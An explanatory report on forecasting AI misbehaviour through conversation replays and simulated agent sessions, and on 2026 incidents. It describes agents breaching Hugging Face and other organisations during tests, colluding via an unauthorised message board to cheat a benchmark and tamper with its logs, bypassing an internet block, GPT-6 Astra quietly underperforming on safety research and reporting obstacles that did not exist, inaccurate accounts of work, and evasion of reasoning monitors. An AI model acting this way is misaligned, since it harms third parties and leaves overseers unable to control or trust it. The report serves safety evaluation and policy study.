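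Even in a realistic conversation, a model can suspect it is being tested when something goes wrong. According to one reply to the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models tend to mention testing when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. Such events also happen in real use, so removing all of them would make the replay less realistic.

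### What a replay can miss

Replaying real conversations is a poor way to find very rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing conversations that are more likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimated rate for that choice. They still think people need to test models by trying to provoke failures.

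It is also hard to know whether the audit detects new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues found none in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, and conclude that no new kind of misalignment occurred in more than about 0.003% of answers. At that rate they would expect 20 cases, with only about a 1 in 200 chance of seeing fewer than ten. But this assumes that the audit always detects a fault that appears at least ten times. The evidence for that is one fairly common fault, calculator hacking, which the audit would have found in GPT-5.1 before its release.

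OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives some reason to doubt that human reviewers would see unforeseen kinds of misbehaviour. The company tested a monitor that rates the severity of misbehaviour by its coding agents from 0 to 4. Reviewers mostly read cases rated 3 or 4. To imitate a fault nobody had thought of, OpenAI removed the description of a particular kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still gave 95% of the severity-3 cases at least a 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. Most such cases would therefore have shown up in the data, but a person might never have read many of them.

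New abilities create a different problem, because if a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't, people will start asking for them, and old conversations don't contain those requests. The GPT-5 models were similar enough that this caused only modest errors, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

The replay also tests only one answer at a time. The old model wrote the earlier answers, so the new one never has to deal with the results of its own behaviour. In early experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. That finding may hold for faults that appear in a single answer, but it is less reassuring about faults that build up over a long conversation, as sycophancy can.

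A forecast can match the observed rate of misbehaviour and still be wrong about the true rate, because the same grader labels the answers before and after the release and its mistakes affect both figures. If a fault occurs in 40 of 100,000 answers and the grader always misses half the cases, the forecast and the observed rate could both be 20 per 100,000. The error factor would be 1, although the fault was twice as common as measured. For some kinds of deception, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning to judge what the model intended. If future models reason less openly, both rates could fall without any improvement in behaviour.

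### Public conversations for outside testers

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private conversations, so outsiders can't repeat its forecasts. They can instead replay WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to older OpenAI models in return for permission to publish what they wrote.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts from the replays were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a surprisingly good result, given that the conversations were about two years old and the newer models behave quite differently.

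But some forecasts missed by far more than the average. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) compared WildChat with real use for five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. A forecast of 10 in 100,000 could therefore mean a real rate of anything from about 1 to 110 in 100,000. The errors were about 37 times as large for the six faults most closely connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools. WildChat contains little work of that kind. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

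Outside testers usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. In Williams and colleagues' tests, hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error factor for misalignment from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger set of models, hiding it made errors for concealed uncertainty about three times as large. This makes sense, because a grader that sees only a confident answer can hardly tell that the model was unsure.

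With public data, researchers can also compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each answer was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulating high-stakes misbehaviour. The WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of these models.

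The WildChat test may measure a general tendency that also matters in dangerous situations, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as careless answers and failures to follow instructions. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. The agreement is only between two tests, and they could check only OpenAI's models against real conversations. Other developers could help by publishing how well WildChat predicts their own models' behaviour, which would reveal no private conversations.

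### Simulated tools for agents

A coding agent's session is much harder to replay than a chat. It may include hundreds of commands that read or change files, and those files may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model run such commands on real systems could cause the damage that the developer wants to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead used another AI model to imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had used coding agents. The imitating model had a record of the original session, a copy of the code from the time, and read-only access to network services. It could also look up how tools had responded in other sessions.

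A separate model checked the result by comparing each simulated session with the real one and guessing which was real. It chose the simulation 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when the imitator had all of it. A rate of 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. The rates of misbehaviour were also similar when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions. But the original session is less helpful when a new model takes a very different approach, and those may be the cases a developer most needs to understand.

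The imitation was somewhat less convincing with a later model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the simulated session passed for the real one 42% of the time, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. The replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severely unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI's staff began using the model, monitoring showed an increase similar in size to the one predicted. This is some of the best evidence that the method can work for agents, although the system card describes the match only in general terms.

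### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI still uses replays for its releases, with some improvements. In the GPT-5.5 system card, it called the method experimental and warned that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it compared a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, so that errors common to both would largely cancel out. In the new model's system card, OpenAI forecast that forbidden sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and that bad answers about mental health would fall by about 40%.

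Those were the only two clear changes in forbidden content, but OpenAI used a lenient statistical test. It counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and didn't adjust for testing several faults at once. If it tested ten faults and none had really changed, on average one would still count as significant.

The GPT-5.6 card should also have shown how well the GPT-5.5 forecasts turned out. OpenAI says in the card that it couldn't check them fairly because it had changed the simulation so much that the new measurements weren't comparable with the old forecasts. The published forecasts of harassment were about 56 in 100,000 for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and outsiders can't tell how much of that difference comes from the models. The forum version of Williams and colleagues' paper says that safety tests should be forecasts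 "with post-release scorecards". OpenAI could provide these scorecards by running the old measurement again after each release, even if it has a better one by then. It says it will prioritise this in future.

By September 2026 OpenAI was replaying agents' work on a larger model. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's system card for Astra says the model's "monitorability" had declined, meaning its misbehaviour was harder to detect, for example from its reasoning. A real improvement is quite possible, but warnings would also halve if both models misbehaved equally often and the monitor caught, say, 80% of serious cases with Sol and only 40% with Astra. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would need to have people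 search a random sample of the sessions that triggered no warning.

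## The agent incidents of 2026: what tests missed and how long discovery took

Developers can count misbehaviour in replays and monitoring only when a person or a program recognises it. In 2026 agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems without permission, and an incident involving Google's Gemini also came to light. Much of this happened during tests meant to show what the models might do in the world, so the testing itself caused some of the damage.

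### From incident to disclosure

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents took a limited amount of private data and gained control of at least one server. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

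An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI knew about it by some point in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Press accounts differ on what the agent reached. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* describes a health care statistics site, while Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* refers to the public health insurance system as a whole. A statistics site may hold no patient records, so the two descriptions imply very different levels of harm.

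*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests, starting in April. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a company database with several hundred rows of real data. Software that Claude Mythos 5 published online ran on 15 outside systems, including one at a security company. An unreleased research model got into a third company's application.

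The table includes a later OpenAI incident, in which an agent in training got around a block on internet access and contacted a public chatbot. The table gives the lag as a range when only the month of an event is known.

| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Disclosed | Days to discovery | Days from discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | 85–114 | 6 |
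| Google's Gemini | May | Unclear | About 19 September | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the government | 44–74 | 10–40 |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 | 1 |
| OpenAI, training run | 20 September | 20 September | 25 September | Under 1 | 5 |

The Gemini dates give only the total delay, which was between 111 and 141 days. In Anthropic's case, more than 90% of the time between the earliest breach and its publication had passed before Anthropic knew about the breach. In the Medicare case, by contrast, OpenAI knew for at least ten days before disclosing what it had found.

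### Who was watching

Anthropic started looking on 23 July because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach two days earlier. It searched the records of 141,006 test runs and had found all three incidents by the next day. The evidence had been in its files for up to 16 weeks.

Six of those runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 records at random would have had a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. Anthropic found them because it knew to look for signs that a model had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, had known the connection was open.

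Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems, and OpenAI learned of its role in that attack partly through Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that when OpenAI asked for the stolen credentials to be cancelled, it learned that they already had been.

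OpenAI had chances to catch the problem much earlier. Its agents were supposed to work separately, but on 12 May one left a note for others on a shared server. On 26 May an agent got unauthorised access to the internet. An internal team saw examples of both kinds of behaviour in late May, more than six weeks before the breach. In early July the agents' activity crashed the server. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed. The people in charge of the repair didn't know what the other team had seen or what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

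By then OpenAI was using AI monitors to read the written reasoning of many models in training and most of the coding agents its staff used, but it wasn't using them on these evaluations. The alert that finally led to the discovery, on 19 July, came from ordinary security software that detected unusual use of credentials.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, which would have been at least nine days sooner. But OpenAI improved those monitors after studying the incident, an advantage no monitor would have had in July.

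The September incident was a fairer test, because nobody had seen it in advance. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The alert came far sooner than the one in July, which followed the first unauthorised internet access in May by 54 days. Stopping the run still took longer than OpenAI's August rule for the most severe alerts allows. Under that rule, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. One quick detection also can't show how many other incidents the monitors missed.

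### What earlier tests had said about the models

The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never intended to release. Developers publish system cards when they release a model, so this one had no system card, and the public record could not have contained a warning about it.

GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, copying some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset. METR had already reported that it cheated at a high rate, and OpenAI had forecast from its replay that it would take severely unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. Both warnings pointed in the right direction, but they were based on how often individual runs went wrong, and in July the agents worked together.

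Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how that happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out their findings. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, says in his summary that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board. Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheated answers, and tried to tamper with its logs.

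The attack could not have raised the agents' scores. According to OpenAI, the agents had read online that the test checks how a model found its answer as well as whether the answer is right. OpenAI's version checked only the answer, which most of the agents already had. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have seen a successful model and no sign of the attack.

The choice of tasks contributed too. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Impossible tasks gave persistent agents a reason to look for answers outside the test, a different problem from the one in SWE-bench, where broken tasks made scores misleading.

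Cooperation between agents also makes a low failure rate less reassuring. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt. If it fell from 50% of agents to 0.5%, about six out of 1,200 agents would still misbehave. That would be tolerable if the six acted alone, but in July one agent's discoveries led others to join in, and some agents that hesitated went ahead after another agent told them to. Other agents refused to take part, so a test of cooperation would have to measure how far misbehaviour spreads as well as how often it starts.

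The hundredfold figure supports OpenAI's claim, in its preview of GPT-6 Astra, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If OpenAI is right, the breach is weak evidence of what customers were likely to experience and better evidence of what can happen in a developer's own research, where staff run newer models with fewer safeguards. ITPro notes that most of the known incidents came from internal evaluations.

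Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR's investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the first messages in May, the team's observations later that month, and the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own network up to 19 July. The investigators could explain the agents' behaviour during the breach, but not why OpenAI had taken so long to notice it.

### When a model mistakes the world for a test

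In Anthropic's incidents, the models made the opposite error to evaluation awareness. They mistook real companies for part of the exercise because the instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access.

The three models responded differently when the evidence began to suggest that they were acting on real systems. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its software would be wrong if the internet were real, but then concluded that it wasn't, partly because the system's clock showed 2026. The research model, the newest of the three, concluded that its target was real and stopped.

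Anthropic says this is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns against relying on it. Each of the three models faced a different scenario, and only one was the newest model. To test the idea, Anthropic would have to run all three models through the same scenarios many times, with the same clues that the target is real.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its staff had given the models false information. That explains why the models started, but it is a weaker defence of Opus 4.7, which continued after working out the truth. An ordinary alignment test would have struggled to find this fault, because the model would have to believe the target was real, and the most convincing target is a real company.

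### Tests made from incidents

After an incident, evaluators know that a failure can happen and have detailed records of the conditions in which it did. OpenAI used the Hugging Face breach to build a test of whether a model stays within its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Business Standard reports that in October OpenAI described testing its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including some in which agents try to evade or disable the monitors.

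Everyday use can also show what to test. OpenAI's researchers noticed that Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or reported obstacles that didn't exist when they asked it to help with safety research. Its reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to do worse, and the monitors raised no alarm. OpenAI then built a test that presented otherwise similar coding tasks as either safety research or capabilities work. According to results quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra met about 10% of the hidden criteria when the task was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities work. The gap grew by half when Astra was told to be careful.

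OpenAI's Marcus Williams says there is no evidence that this was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that Astra finds the tasks questionable but doesn't want to refuse openly. People who worked with the model found the fault first, and the test to measure it came afterwards.

A test made from an incident shows well whether the same failure would recur, but it is less informative about the next failure. After July, OpenAI began to train its models on the specific behaviours behind the breach, such as continuing with impossible tasks and trusting instructions from unknown agents. A model with this training should do well on a test built from the same breach but could still go wrong in a situation that looks different. The score of 0% is also uncertain. If OpenAI ran the test 100 times, a true failure rate of up to about 3% would be compatible with seeing no failures.

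### Two tests that disagree about Astra

The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release on a similar trait and got the opposite ranking. It used simulated cybersecurity tasks and counted how often a model completed a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people rely on, although nobody had asked for one. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the rates:

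| Model | OpenAI's test: exceeded its authorised target | UK institute's test: completed an unrequested attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

The institute's result is unlikely to be due to chance. If each model had 48 runs, a number that fits both percentages (3 and 14 runs), the 23-point gap would be about three times its standard error. GPT-5.5 scored 0%, but on fewer tests. With 20 runs, for example, that score would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, so GPT-5.5 may have been no better than Sol.

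Part of the explanation may be that the institute's figure combines willingness with ability:

completed attacks = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose Sol attempts an attack in 50% of runs and succeeds in 12% of those attempts, while Astra attempts an attack in 40% of runs and succeeds in 75% of those attempts. Sol would complete an attack in 6% of runs and Astra in 30%, so Astra would look five times as dangerous by completed attacks, even though it tried less often. OpenAI's test counts going beyond the authorised target, which may require much less skill than completing an attack, so a less capable model could still fail it often.

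The institute also saw signs of willingness, so ability probably isn't the whole explanation. Astra sometimes continued after instructions had made clear that anything not listed was out of scope. In some runs it reasoned that an action was outside its permission, then took the action anyway because it seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

The institute tested Astra with its cyber-classifier safeguards switched off, so the result describes the underlying model more than the product customers use. Astra may also have recognised either test, which could have made it more willing to attack in the institute's simulation, if it took the stakes to be unreal, and more likely to hold back in OpenAI's, if it took itself to be watched. The institute acknowledged that awareness of the simulation could have affected its results, but said the model had still failed to follow instructions.

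OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's own test and its replay of internal coding tasks support that claim, but the institute's test doesn't. OpenAI's test is more relevant to a company that wants to know whether the training after July fixed the July problem, while the institute's is more relevant to a laboratory that plans to run Astra without its filters. Testers could settle the disagreement by running both models on both tests with identical safeguards and reporting attempts separately from successes.

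The institute's findings became public on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. OpenAI may have seen them sooner, but the first customers had only OpenAI's account of the model's behaviour when they chose it.

### A model that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped the plan because of internal safety tests. The model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the company did not name.

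Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in the new version, which was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult work, but didn't meet the standard for staying within its authorisation or reporting back to users. Persistence is useful to someone who leaves an agent to finish a long job, but it also kept the agents working on ExploitGym's unsolved tasks.

This is one of the clearest cases of an evaluation changing a decision before any customer could use the model. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised that behavioural faults could block a launch, and here it kept that promise at some commercial cost.

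Outsiders can't tell how much the tests influenced the decision, because OpenAI published neither the model's scores nor the threshold for passing, and it was already under pressure over the summer's incidents. It is also impossible to check whether the tests were right, because nobody will learn what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done in public.

Withholding a model from customers also doesn't stop its developer from using it internally. According to ITPro, OpenAI didn't say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra. The Hugging Face breach had come from a model that was never for sale. Engadget reports that OpenAI planned to look for the root cause and to reuse the same base model, with further training that rewards the right behaviour.

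GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after the news of the cancellation. According to its system card, as quoted by thezvi, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may well be better than GPT-6.1, but nobody outside OpenAI can compare them without GPT-6.1's scores.

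The card also says that the new model showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. thezvi argues that because models are learning to recognise tests, an unchanged score implies worse behaviour in use. That would follow if recognising a test makes Astra behave better, which OpenAI could check with a paired comparison.

An outside comparison was more favourable. Fakti.bg reports that the security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios and found that GPT-6.2 Astra broke the rules to seek a high score in 0.8% of cases, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Astra would also average 0.8% if it cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A customer whose work resembled that scenario would then see far more cheating than other customers.

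The change in behaviour may be easier for ordinary users to see. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* says the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI advises developers to specify which decisions need a person and to have the model check before doing anything irreversible.

### Would reporting deadlines have helped?

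Three sets of rules now specify how quickly developers should report serious incidents. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily as a way to comply with the AI Act, sets limits that vary by type of harm, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

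All of these deadlines start when the developer finds out, so they could not have shortened the nine days before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI disclosed its role a day later. Anthropic published its findings six days after discovering them, and the strictest deadline would have cut three days from a total of at least 91.

The Medicare case had the most to gain. OpenAI learned of it between 1 and 31 August and told the Australian government on 10 September:

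| Rule | Time allowed after discovery | Possible saving in the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | 0–25 days |
| EU code of practice | 5 days | 5–35 days |
| New York | 72 hours | 7–37 days |

Those savings assume that the incident would have been reportable and that the authorities receiving the report, in California, New York or the EU, would have passed it on to Australia. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's definition is similar. A breach that exposes some private data might not meet either definition, and it is less clear how the EU code treats a research model that a company never puts on the market.

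A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can reward a developer for not looking. Anthropic's search of its records brought it extra work and bad publicity, while a company that hadn't searched would have had nothing to report. A duty to monitor evaluations, or to review their logs within a fixed time, would address the time before discovery, which was the longer part of the delay. If Anthropic had repeated its one-day search every two weeks from April, it could have found each breach within about 15 days.

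That depends on knowing what to search for. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log all such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious. METR had already documented dozens more across the major developers. A shared record would let one company search for a failure another had found, as Anthropic did within two days of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had seen the first signs of its problem in May, but the other developers had no way to learn about them until July.
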